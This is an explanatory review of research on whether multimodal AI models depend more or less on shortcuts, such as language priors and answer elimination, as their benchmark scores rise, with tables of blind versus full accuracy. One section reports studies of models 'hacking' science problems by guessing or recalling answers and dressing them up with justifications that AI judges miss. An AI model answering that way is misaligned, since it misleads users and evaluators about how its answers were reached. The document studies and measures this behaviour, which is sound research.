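# Why multimodal models can become more accurate and rely more on shortcuts at the same time

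## What the dispute is about

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. Researchers compare these models mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions about images or videos with known correct answers. Scores have risen quickly, but what the rise reflects is less clear, because a model can often answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. The dispute is about whether models do this more often or less often as they improve.

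Suppose a photograph shows a street with a red bus, and the question is "What colour is the London double-decker in this picture?", with the options green, red, white and purple. A model gets the same point for answering "red" whether it finds the bus and identifies its colour, relies on the fact that London double-deckers are nearly always red, or picks an option at random. The second method works just as well without the photograph, and the third gives the right answer one time in four.

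An answer is grounded if it depends on the relevant content of the image or video. A grounded answer to the bus question would change if the bus were repainted. A shortcut is a cue that lets a model answer a test item correctly without the ability the item is meant to test. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) uses the term similarly, for statistical regularities that let a model answer correctly without the desired behaviour. In the bus question, the shortcut comes from the language prior, which is the answer a model expects from text and general knowledge alone.

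Shortcuts can also depend on the image, so taking the image away exposes only some of them. When Dancette and colleagues searched the training questions of a popular dataset, they found that if a question contained "what" and "sport" and the image contained a racket, the answer was "tennis" 98% of the time. This rule fails when the question is about the sports field in the background, where the right answer is soccer. About 90% of the 1.12 million rules they found combined words with visible objects in this way. *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (2026) describes a similar problem in video, where models faced questions requiring counterfactual reasoning but managed to answer them by confirming that two objects in the clip never touched.

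A guess is an answer given without sufficient evidence. It can be random or informed by cues, so a model that answers "red" with no photograph is guessing, even though its guess is a good one. How a model guesses depends partly on the prompt. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on image questions with the images left out. The model was either given the question as if nothing were missing, or told that there was no image and asked for its best guess. It was less accurate on all three benchmarks when asked to guess, although it had the same evidence in both cases.

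### How the models work and how benchmarks score them

Most multimodal models join a vision encoder to a language model. The vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch contains. A small connecting network converts these vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model receives the image vectors and the question as one sequence and produces the answer piece by piece. Developers usually train the language model on a very large amount of text first, then train the joined system on images paired with text. Some train on images and text together from the start, which makes the two parts less distinct. Video works the same way, with a sample of frames in place of a single image.

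This construction makes it easy for models to rely on shortcuts. The language model had already learned to associate London buses with the colour red before anyone attached a vision encoder to it. At the last step, it computes the most probable answer given everything in the sequence, but the result doesn't have to depend on the image vectors. If the text alone makes "red" probable enough, the photograph may contribute very little.

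The scoring does not correct for this. Multimodal benchmark questions are mostly multiple-choice or true/false because these are easy to collect and grade (*MMReason*, 2025). A program extracts the chosen option, compares it with the answer key and averages the results. A model usually gets no credit for admitting that the evidence is missing, so when it lacks the evidence, it does best by guessing. Of ten influential language-model evaluations reviewed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), only one gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. For video questions, *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) instead distinguishes between a definite answer, a guess that the model labels as a guess, and a refusal. A single accuracy figure treats a correct labelled guess the same as a correct definite answer, and an honest refusal the same as a confident mistake.

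The simplest way to learn something about how a model reaches its answers is to run the test twice, once with all inputs and once with the image or video removed. Full accuracy is the share of items the model answers correctly in the first run, and blind accuracy is the share it answers correctly in the second. The visual gain is full accuracy minus blind accuracy. The retention ratio is blind accuracy divided by full accuracy, or the fraction of the score that remains without the image or video.

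In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) ran both versions on six video benchmarks with Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model from July 2026. The first three columns of figures below are their results, in percent, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Benchmark | Chance | Blind accuracy | Full accuracy | Visual gain (points) | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
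| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 | 46.4 | 0.46 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 47.6 | 80.6 | 33.0 | 0.59 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 40.4 | 84.1 | 43.7 | 0.48 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 49.4 | 74.7 | 25.3 | 0.66 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 37.8 | 82.6 | 44.8 | 0.46 |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 68.2 | 41.5 | 0.39 |

The model kept about half its accuracy on average without seeing a frame. Some of that is luck, since random guessing scores 37.3% on QBench-Video, but the model's accuracy without video was above chance on every benchmark. When Piercy and colleagues hid the question and options but kept the video, accuracy fell to roughly chance. Shuffling the options hardly changed the scores with full input, so a preference for certain answer letters doesn't explain the result. They also wrote a simple set of rules, with no model involved, that picks an answer from the wording of the question and options.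 It beat chance by 3 to 10 points, and the model without video beat it on all six benchmarks.

They also removed the answer options but kept the video. On EgoSchema, accuracy dropped from 80.6% to either 22.6% or 30.2%, depending on which of two language models graded the free-text answers. When another model matched the same answers to the nearest option, 73.9% were correct, so most of the drop on this benchmark came from strict grading of loosely worded answers rather than from the loss of a shortcut.

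Models can also answer many questions about still images without seeing the images. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, gave questions without their images to five of the smaller recent models (GPT-5-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini). Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level exam questions. They attribute these answers to wording or options that leave only one plausible choice, and to questions that test facts the model has already learned.

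*HumanVQA* (2026) used 960 items to test models ranging from old systems that only match pictures with captions to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Full accuracy ranged from 57% to 94%, while blind accuracy ranged only from 49% to 60%. On these items, at least, most of the gap between the weakest and strongest models depended on having the image.

### Answering from the question alone, 2015 to 2021

Researchers noticed the problem almost as soon as they had models that could answer questions about images. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) trained a version of its model without image input. On DAQUAR, an early dataset of questions about indoor scenes, this language-only version scored 17.15%, against 19.43% for the best version with vision. People who answered without seeing the images scored 7.86%. The model presumably did better because it had learned which answers were common in the dataset.

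*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) documented the same weakness in the much larger VQA dataset. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", always answering "yes" gave 87% accuracy. Part of the reason was that the people writing the questions could see the image and tended to ask about things that were in it, such as a clock tower. A model that received only the question scored 48.2% on this dataset, while the winner of the 2016 VQA competition, which also received the image, scored 60.4%.

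Their remedy was to pair the images. For each question, workers saw 24 pictures similar to the original and chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the image must give the same answer for both pictures, so it gets at least one wrong. This is an early form of the counterfactual pair, which is two items with similar surface cues but different correct answers. For the bus question, the second item would have the same street and the same wording, but a white double-decker. Later pairs control the difference more tightly. *Evaluating Multi-Modal Language Models Through Concept Hacking* uses 45 such pairs. In one, a bridge of constant width appears to narrow with distance, while in the altered version the bridge actually narrows.

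The rebalanced dataset, VQA v2, partly achieved what its makers hoped. Without retraining, the competition winner's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2% and the language-only model's from 48.2% to 41.4%. After training on the full balanced set, they reached 59.1% and 43.0%, which widened the gap between them from about 12 points to 16. But workers could find no suitable second picture for 22% of the questions. If a question asks the colour of a banana, for example, there may be no similar picture with an answer other than yellow. Some apparent dataset bias reflects regularities in the world, so rebalancing with real photographs will not remove all of it.

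Later repairs included VQA-CP, which rearranged the old questions so that the common answers differed between training and test, and GQA-OOD, which tested on questions with rare answers. Dancette and colleagues collected the cases in which their simple rules, such as the one about rackets, gave the wrong answer. Existing models did markedly worse on these cases, and most techniques for reducing bias barely helped. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) describe the history of such tests as adversarial, with each generation designed to expose what the previous one missed. MMMU belongs to the recent generation of expert-level tests, and small models now answer half of its questions without the images.

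The models of 2016 learned their shortcuts from the training portion of the same dataset researchers used to test them. A current model, by contrast, has knowledge that its language model learned from a vast body of text. As models improve, both this knowledge and their ability to read images grow, and the early work could not settle which contributes more to rising scores.

### The two hypotheses

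Ideal evolution is the hypothesis that models rely less on shortcuts as they become more capable. On this view, weak models fall back on the language prior because they read images badly, and better vision makes this unnecessary. As accuracy rises, a growing share of correct answers should therefore be grounded in the image.

Opportunistic evolution is the hypothesis that models rely more on shortcuts as they become more capable. A stronger model can draw on more background knowledge, detect fainter hints in the wording and eliminate implausible options more reliably. If these abilities raise its score, accuracy and shortcut use should rise together. "Opportunistic" describes a pattern in the answers and doesn't imply that the model has intentions. Both labels name hypotheses, and a researcher whose results fit one of them does not necessarily believe it.

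Both hypotheses predict that full accuracy will rise, so a rising score is not evidence for one over the other. For example, an older model might score 60% with the images and 40% without them, while a newer one scores 80% with them.

- If the newer model's blind accuracy is 42%, the visual gain has grown from 20 points to 38 and the retention ratio has fallen from 0.67 to 0.53. This is the pattern that ideal evolution predicts.
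- If its blind accuracy is 64%, the visual gain has shrunk to 16 points and the ratio has risen to 0.80, as opportunistic evolution predicts.
- If its blind accuracy is 54%, the visual gain has grown to 26 points, but the ratio has also crept up, from 0.667 to 0.675. Now the answer depends on which measure one prefers.

Blind accuracy measures what a model can do without the image, which may differ from what it does with the image. A model that knows more about London will answer more bus questions correctly blind, even if it checks the photograph whenever it has one. The white bus is a more direct test of whether a model relies on the image. Better models should answer "white" more reliably under ideal evolution but "red" more often under opportunistic evolution, in which case their accuracy would rise only on benchmarks where the bus is usually red.

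Real comparisons are rarely clear-cut. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) gave 14 models only the text and measured how far their accuracy exceeded the 25% chance level. Proprietary models exceeded it by 14.3 points on average and open models by 17.2. If the proprietary models are more capable, this is some evidence for ideal evolution, but the difference is only about three points, and whether a model is proprietary is a crude measure of its capability.

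### Why the direction may not be fixed

It is also possible that neither hypothesis holds in general, because the direction depends on the benchmark and on the training.

The choice of benchmark matters because shortcuts help more on some items than on others. *ASTERISM* (2026) tests whether models use all the images in multi-image questions. Its developers removed every item that could be answered from one image or the question alone. For 23 models, they then measured what share of the benefit of seeing all the images came from seeing just one. The median share was 0.78 on the removed items and 0.18 on those they kept, and it was higher on the removed items for every model. A developer who tracked progress on the removed items could therefore see accuracy rise as models got better at exploiting one image, but the same improvement would raise accuracy much less on the remaining items.

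The same training can reduce one model's reliance on a shortcut and increase another's. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) trained four models on written reasoning about whether an image is persuasive. The shortcut was to judge an image persuasive merely because it contained something related to the message. The share of positive judgments that rested on this shortcut fell from 65% to 26% in Microsoft's Phi, and it also fell in two other models. In Google's Gemma it rose from 1.8% to 4.4%, a small increase in absolute terms.

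Optimising for correct answers can also make a single system more accurate while weakening its grounding. *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) studied methods that automatically revise the harness, meaning the instructions and tools around a model. With one such method, GEPA, accuracy across two sets of tasks rose by 3.8 points, but the system became worse at marking the part of the image that held the evidence, by 2.9 points on a standard measure of overlap. A model might use a region and still outline it badly, so poor marking alone doesn't prove that the answers ignored the image. But in a test with blurred images, using the small model Qwen3.5-2B, 6.1 of the 7.2 points of accuracy that GEPA had added remained, so most of that improvement did not depend on fine visual detail.

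## The case that better models rely less on shortcuts

The view that models rely less on shortcuts as they improve rests on three claims. First, shortcuts fail on some items, so a model with a near-perfect score must have another method. Second, a model that reads images well has less need to guess. Third, developers look for shortcut behaviour and train against it. Some evidence supports each claim, but the best evidence that larger models rely less on language cues comes mostly from one model family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL.

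### Shortcuts run out near the top of a benchmark

The best model in HumanVQA scored 94% with the images, and no model exceeded 60% without them, so the best model must have needed the images for at least a third of the items. A model that scores 57% with images could have gotten nearly all of its correct answers by guessing. As full accuracy approaches 100%, the retention ratio must fall unless blind accuracy also rises, and the items limit how far blind accuracy can rise.

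Counterfactual pairs make shortcuts less effective, because a model that ignores the image cannot score above 50% on them. A model that scores 90% must get both items right in at least 80% of the pairs, which it can hardly do without responding to a difference between the two images.

This argument only applies where shortcuts fail, though. If 95 of every 100 buses in a test are red, a model can score 95% on their color without using the images. A model that uses the images to identify the white buses may still rely on the language prior for the red ones. Some shortcuts also use the image, like the rule that a racket means tennis, so a model can need the image and still give an answer that isn't grounded.

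### Better vision and the need to guess

Models have almost certainly become better at reading images. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models released between 2017 and 2025, from an early captioning system to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Each model described 100 photographs from MS-COCO, a standard dataset of mostly simple scenes, and 100 film frames showing complicated social situations. Twenty people also described each image, and 50 others voted on which description was best. The researchers scored the models' descriptions by how close they were in meaning to the winner. Describing a scene is a useful test here because a model can't eliminate answer options or exploit the wording of a question.

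On the film frames, the four older models' descriptions did worse than the lowest-ranked human descriptions, while those of the five newer models came close to the highest-ranked. One frame shows a boy yelping as a nurse vaccinates him. The 2017 system described "a young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man", whereas a 2024 OpenAI model described a medical professional giving a young patient an injection. The newer models also rarely missed or misnamed important objects, or described objects that weren't there.

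Film frames circulate online, so the newer models might have seen them in training. To check this, Murlidaran and Eckstein collected another 100 images that nobody had posted online when the models came out. The newer models again came close to human performance, and the one older model the researchers retested again did much worse. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

This is good evidence of better vision but only indirect evidence about shortcuts, because the researchers never tested the models without the images. They did black out a third of each image at a time to see which regions mattered most. The newer models still sometimes depended on different regions from people, which might happen if a model infers a scene from one telling detail. Another weakness is that the researchers used text representations from GPT and Gemini models to grade descriptions by models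 from the same two families, and checked this scoring against human ratings for only three of the older models.

Progress on more specialised images is less regular. *A Visual Grounding Benchmark for Retinal OCT with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to locate the evidence for their answers in retinal scans. Larger and newer models usually did better. The smallest InternVL3.5 model, for example, scored 13.1% on a measure that penalises both missed and spurious regions, against 2.6% for its predecessor. But InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL both did worse with 8 billion parameters than with 4 billion.

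Better vision may not replace guessing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL questions with a blank or wrong image and measured how often it answered as if the image supported the answer. The rate was 45.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version, 38.6% at 32 billion and 28.1% at 72 billion. Most of the fall came from blank images, where the rate dropped from 73.9% for the smallest model to 36.5% for the largest. When the image was a wrong one of the same general kind, the rate was 37.5% for the smallest model, 39.2% for the middle one and 30.2% for the largest. The larger models were therefore much better at detecting blank images but only slightly better at detecting a mismatch between image and question, which is closer to what grounding requires.

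### Do larger models use language cues less?

*CHIMERA* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test. It aims to distinguish real understanding of diagrams from several shortcuts that can produce correct answers without it. The researchers collected 7,500 diagrams from Wikipedia and used 1,500 of them to test 15 freely downloadable models from seven families. Each diagram came with four multiple-choice questions, which covered recognising an element, relations between elements, background knowledge and inference. The researchers also presented the same information as a plain graph and as sentences.

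These versions let the researchers estimate three effects. If a model memorised the original diagrams in training, it should do better on them than on the plain graphs, and the models scored about 2 points higher. If a model answers from memorised facts, it should do worse at recognising elements, where facts help little, than at the supposedly harder questions, and the models scored about 5 points lower. The researchers measured the effect of cues in the wording and options by asking the recognition questions with a blank image. They put this effect at about 15%, which is probably the margin over the 25% expected from random guessing.

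In one of their examples, the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 had to identify the colour that represented the television channel ITV4 in a graph it could not see. It reasoned that the colour was probably distinct from those of the other channels and guessed teal, which was correct.

Larger models depended less on these cues. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than the 3-billion-parameter version when given the diagrams (94.3% against 88.2%), but lower when given blank images. This matches ideal evolution, in which full accuracy rises while blind accuracy falls.

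The way Chi and colleagues chose their questions may have contributed to this result. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the questions, then discarded diagrams if Gemini could answer the recognition question without seeing them. If larger models pick up the same cues as Gemini, this filter removed the items they were most likely to guess correctly but kept cues that only smaller models follow.

Their results on memorised knowledge are harder to interpret. They conclude in one passage that larger models rely on it less, but they write in their summary of the same experiment that the shortcut tends to be more pronounced in larger models. Their scores fit the first claim better. The gap between recognition and the average of the other three tasks shrank from 11.9 points in the smallest LLaVA-1.6 model to 5.6 in the largest, and from 4.6 to 3.0 in Llama 3.2. It didn't decline steadily in Qwen2.5-VL,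 where it went from 1.7 to 0.7 to 1.6 to 0.9 as size increased. Models that score around 95% on every task can't have large gaps, whether or not they rely on memorised knowledge. Recognition scores were also about 2 points lower than scores on the other tasks when the models received the information as sentences, which suggests that part of the gap is unrelated to how they read diagrams.

A more serious problem is that results from Qwen2.5-VL may not apply to other models. *Melange* (2026) tested 23 models for social stereotyping and compared their fairness scores on text and on images that carried the same kind of information. In Qwen2.5-VL, the drop in score from text to images shrank from 0.345 at 3 billion parameters to 0.098 at 72 billion. The 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 had the largest drop of any model tested. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*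 (2026) used software diagrams in which the arrows contradict what a model would expect from the names. Larger versions of Qwen3 did better on these diagrams, while larger versions of InternVL3.5 did worse. On a harder version of the test, most of the larger open models did worse than the smallest.

Even Qwen2.5-VL does not improve with size on every test. In *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025), Qwen models did better with 7 billion parameters than with 3 billion on tests with celebrity faces and words, but their performance collapsed at 72 billion. The researchers suspected that models were relying on knowledge of the world instead of visual cues. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used tasks in which models had to override strong prior knowledge, as in the concept-hacking pair with the narrowing bridge. The smallest open model, Qwen2.5-VL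 with 7 billion parameters, was the most accurate open model, at only 16.6%. The much larger Pixtral Large gave the answer that matched its prior knowledge 72.3% of the time.

### Comparing stronger and weaker groups of models

One can also compare groups of models that differ in accuracy, rather than sizes within a family. *Modality Fault Lines* makes this possible with results for 14 models on 273 items that combine text, sound and images or video. Its main experiment damaged these inputs but left them intelligible, for example by dropping words or adding visual noise. It also removed some inputs entirely. With only text, the models scored an average of 16 points above chance, and the lead was smaller for the more accurate proprietary models. The averages below, in percent, come from the paper's scores for individual models.

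| Inputs | Six proprietary models | Eight open models |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80.1 | 69.2 |
| Everything except images or video | 67.0 | 56.9 |
| Text only | 39.2 | 42.2 |
| Question and options only | 33.5 | 31.7 |

The text-only result fits ideal evolution, but it is an imperfect measure of shortcuts. The text in these items includes part of the evidence, so some of the text-only answers may have been legitimate. With only the question and options, the proprietary models did slightly better than the open ones, but both groups kept the same share, about 15%, of the margin over chance they had with all inputs. Removing the images or video lowered the proprietary models' scores by 13.1 points and the open models' by 12.2, so the two groups had nearly the same visual gain.

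All six proprietary models are also versions of Gemini, from 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, so the comparison is between Gemini and a mixture of open models. Within the Gemini group, the two most accurate models also had the highest text-only scores and the least accurate model had the lowest, the opposite of the pattern between the groups. Heavy visual noise lowered both groups' scores by about 11 points. The study gives ideal evolution very little support.

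### Training against shortcuts

Developers can try to reduce reliance on shortcuts through training, even if greater capability alone doesn't reduce it. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) trained models selectively on material for which the image supplies more information. The researchers then added misleading text to test questions and measured what fraction of its normal accuracy the model kept. Their training raised that fraction by 12.9 points, compared with 1.7 points for a method that adjusts the model's predictions as it answers, without changing its training.

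Larger models may respond better to such training. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trained Qwen2.5-VL to withhold an answer when the image didn't support one. One version of the training cut unsupported answers to 6.0% at 32 billion parameters and 2.3% at 72 billion, but at 7 billion it raised them from 45.0% to 55.0%. Another version made the smallest model refuse 14.8% of questions it should have answered, compared with 4.6% for the largest. However, the paper trained each of the two larger models only once, and results for the smallest varied by several points between runs.

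The choice of training data matters too. Sarridis and Kompatsiaris (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 CLIP-type models, which match images with text but don't hold conversations. The correlation between model size and performance was 0.68 on ordinary object recognition, 0.48 on a test with one misleading cue, and 0.05 on a test with several. Carefully selected training data helped more consistently, improving results by up to 25% over unselected data at similar size. These models are simpler than current multimodal ones, but the result suggests that whether better models rely less on shortcuts depends more on developers' decisions, such as the choice of training data, than on model size.

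### Successive versions of the same model

If developers are reducing shortcuts, each version of a model should rely on them less than the last. Comparing versions is also fairer than comparing companies, whose models differ in many other ways. The best evidence comes from *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), but its problems, in mathematics, physics and chemistry, are text-only. It can therefore show whether developers are reducing shortcuts in reasoning, but not whether models use images more.

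Ren and colleagues call a solution a hack if it replaces the step that the problem is meant to test with guessing, searching or recall. One problem asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope, which the solver should derive from the law of elasticity. A model got stuck, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and received full credit after adding a two-line justification.

The audit covered 2,577 solutions by successive versions of three models. The figures are the share of solutions that were hacks, whether or not the answer was right.

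- In GPT, the share fell from 49.5% in version 5.1 to 39.1% in 5.2 and 37.0% in 5.4.
- In Gemini Pro, it fell from 20.7% in version 2.5 to 14.9% in 3 and 13.4% in 3.1.
- In Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 43.2% in 4.6 and 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8.

Accuracy rose with each new version of GPT and Gemini. Claude Opus 4.8 was both less accurate and more prone to hacks than 4.7. This still fits the idea that more capable models take fewer shortcuts, but it contradicts the assumption that each new version will be better. Even after the improvement, the latest GPT and Gemini models tested used hacks in 37% and 13% of their solutions, respectively.

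All these figures depend on AI judges. A single model from another company judged each series of versions. In the rest of the study, a panel of models decided by majority vote, and Ren and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of experts on 300 solutions. The panel missed 39% of the hacks the experts identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. An earlier single judge often missed guesses accompanied by text that read like analysis. If newer models write more convincing justifications, a judge will miss more of their hacks, which could account for part of the measured decline.

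Hacks also became more common as problems got harder. They made up 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. This supports the claim that models take shortcuts mainly when they can't solve a problem properly. It also means the rate may not keep falling if developers replace each benchmark with a harder one once models master it.

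Prohibiting shortcuts partly worked. The strictest instructions, which also allowed the models to give up, reduced hacks from 22.3% to 6.9% of solutions and accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%. Accuracy excluding hacks fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So most of the lost points came from hacks, although the instructions also discouraged some proper solutions.

Whether stronger models rely less on hacks depends partly on what one counts. The table gives percentages for older and newer models from two companies. The last column is ordinary accuracy minus accuracy excluding hacks.

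| Model | Accuracy | Hacks among all solutions | Hacks among correct answers | Problems answered correctly by a hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 50.3 | 28.8 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 22.7 | 23.9 | 10.9 |

In both pairs, the newer model used hacks in a smaller share of its solutions, and hacks made up a smaller share of its correct answers. Yet it used hacks to answer more than twice as many problems correctly as the older model did. Stronger models need hacks less often and are better at making them work than weaker models, whose hacks usually lead to wrong answers. Only 7% of GPT-4.1's hacks led to a correct answer.

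## The case that better models rely more on shortcuts

Ren and colleagues found that, on the science problems they studied, stronger models took shortcuts less often than weaker ones but used them to answer more than twice as many problems correctly. The case for opportunistic evolution starts from this kind of success. A better multimodal model usually contains a better language model, and benchmarks reward a correct answer however the model reached it, so part of any rise in scores can come from better inference without the image.

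This argument is hard to dispute, but it only shows that accuracy and shortcut use *can* rise together. For that to happen, models have to get better at answering without the image and also have to answer the same way when they are given it. There is good evidence that they are getting better at answering without the image, but much less about how they answer when they have it.

### What a better language model contributes

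*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) tested multimodal models built on language models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, and varied how much web text each language model learned from, up to 100 billion tokens (pieces of words). Larger language models and more text generally improved multimodal performance, though by different amounts on different kinds of task. This could be because text teaches a model things that help it interpret images or because a model with more knowledge guesses better, and overall scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

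Larger language models may also be more sensitive to cues. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) tested language models on classification and information extraction, using prompts that contained shortcuts. The larger models were more likely to exploit the shortcuts, and models could pick up a shortcut from just one example in the prompt. This is evidence that models use such cues, but it dates from 2023 and involves no images.

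For video, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, describe four ways in which models get the right answer without watching anything:

- The wording gives the answer away. If a question asks how a cookie changes after being decorated, "It becomes more colorful" is a safe choice.
- General knowledge is enough. A person climbing down a cliff is probably relying on a rope.
- The other options are implausible. Someone pouring cooking oil is more likely to pour it into the wok than into the sink or onto the floor.
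- The model imagines a typical scene that happens to match the real one, such as a cat grooming itself.

People who make this case expect models to get better at using general knowledge and eliminating answer options as they become more powerful. Both skills are also useful outside benchmarks, so developers have no reason to limit these abilities.

A language model can score well above chance on a video benchmark without any visual training. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which handles only text, scored 45.0% on VideoMME, a general video benchmark where random guessing scores 25%. Video-LLaVA, an older multimodal model, scored 39.9% with the videos.

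### Answering video questions without the video

Zhang and colleagues gave 17 models the questions and answer options from three benchmarks, without the video or subtitles. VideoMMMU and MMVU test expert or college-level knowledge, and the researchers used only the multiple-choice questions from MMVU. The table shows blind accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly under these conditions, for three pairs of related models.

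| Model | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.2 | 29.8 | 48.6 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 44.3 | 43.9 | 56.0 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.2 | 37.9 | 53.3 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 52.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 | 60.9 |

In each pair, the larger or newer model did better on all three benchmarks. Blind accuracy rose with capability in these pairs, but in CHIMERA the largest Qwen2.5-VL did worse than the smallest when given blank images.

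Zhang and colleagues conclude that 40% to 60% of the questions can be answered from the text alone. That is somewhat too high, because the scores include lucky guesses. If a model works out some answers and picks at random on the rest, GPT-5's 57.1% on MMVU means that it could work out about 47% of the answers, and its 48.2% on VideoMME means about 31%. Gemini 3.1 Pro could work out about 44% on VideoMME. These are still large shares of benchmarks that are supposed to measure video understanding.

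The paper also claims that larger models improve mainly through better language skills, not better vision. It points out that blind accuracy rises with size, for example by 8.9 points on average between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. But this rise alone can't show where most of the improvement comes from. If accuracy with the video rose by 20 points over the same range, more than half of the improvement would still depend on the video.

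Better evidence comes from comparing scores with and without video for Qwen2.5-VL at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and for Gemini Pro 2.5 and 3.1. Accuracy without video was higher for the larger Qwen model and the newer Gemini model, while the gain from adding video often stayed flat or fell. This is close to what opportunistic evolution predicts, although the evidence covers only two pairs of models.

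A model can get better at using video even if its visual gain stays the same. Suppose an older model scores 60% with the video and 40% without it, and a newer one scores 80% and 60%. The visual gain is 20 points for both. If neither model gets a question wrong with the video that it got right without it, the older model needed the video for 60% of the questions and got a third of those right, while the newer one needed it for 40% and got half of those right. The newer model may therefore be better at watching videos. Or its remaining questions may be easier, if the ones it can now answer without the video were the harder ones to answer from the video.

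Two other problems make the rise in blind accuracy harder to interpret. Newer models may have seen some of the benchmark questions in training, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues raise themselves. If so, part of the increase comes from memory rather than better inference. Blind scores also depend on the instructions the model is given. VideoMME's developers reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored under 15% without video, which they took as a sign that the benchmark was robust. Zhang and colleagues found that the model was mostly refusing to answer. When they told it to make its best guess and not to refuse, it scored 41.4%.

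That result counts against the benchmark, but a model that guesses well without the video when told to may still use the video whenever it has one.

### Replacing one input at a time

Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, looked for the same problem in 23 multiple-choice benchmarks, covering everyday scenes, science, charts and text in images. They did not remove an input or leave it blank, because a blank image is unlike anything a model normally receives and may make it behave unpredictably. They swapped it for the corresponding input from another item. There were four conditions:

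- The model gets the right image and the right question.
- It gets the right question with a random image, which measures what it can do with the text.
- It gets the right image with a random question, which measures what it can do with the image and the answer options.
- It gets a random image and a random question, which gives a baseline.

In one example, a model was given a diagram of a brain and correctly answered a question about the layers of the Earth. In another, it identified a symbiotic relationship in an image although the question was about something else.

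The main results came from a majority vote of three Cambrian-1 models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. The models needed both inputs to do much better than the baseline on only four of the 23 benchmarks. When they were given the right question but not the right image, accuracy was 34.9 points above the baseline on AI2D, a set of science diagrams, and 26 points above it on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. When they were given the right image but not the right question, accuracy was 41 points above the baseline on MMBench, a general test. Several of the benchmarks that could be answered from the image alone had been designed to stop models from relying on text.

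Average scores also hid shortcuts in some types of questions. On questions based on COCO images, the text alone gave scores only slightly above the baseline overall, but it helped much more on questions about the relative location of objects.

Larger models were often better at answering from a single input. On MMMU, the 34-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the smaller ones overall, with only the correct image, and with only the correct question. On MMBench, overall and image-only accuracy both rose with size, and on AI2D, text-only accuracy rose. On POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture, neither input alone helped much, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. This pattern would be expected if size mainly helped models exploit shortcuts, but POPE's simple questions may also leave larger models little room to improve.

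The three Cambrian-1 models, however, differ in more than size. The smallest uses Meta's Llama 3 as its language model, the middle one Vicuna, and the largest Nous-Yi. These language models come from different developers and were trained on different data, so the comparison can't separate their effects from the effect of size. Madaan and colleagues also compared four models with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters, released between May 2024 and late 2025. Alibaba's newer Qwen models beat Cambrian-1 on MMBench by about ten percent and had much higher image-only accuracy. On GQA and MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, old and new models relied on single inputs to about the same degree.

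The image-only results don't fit well with the claim that better models neglect the image. A model that recognises symbiosis in a picture and chooses the option that mentions it has used the picture but not the question. If the options make the question obvious, better vision will raise image-only accuracy too. The text-only results have the same limitation as the blind scores on video.

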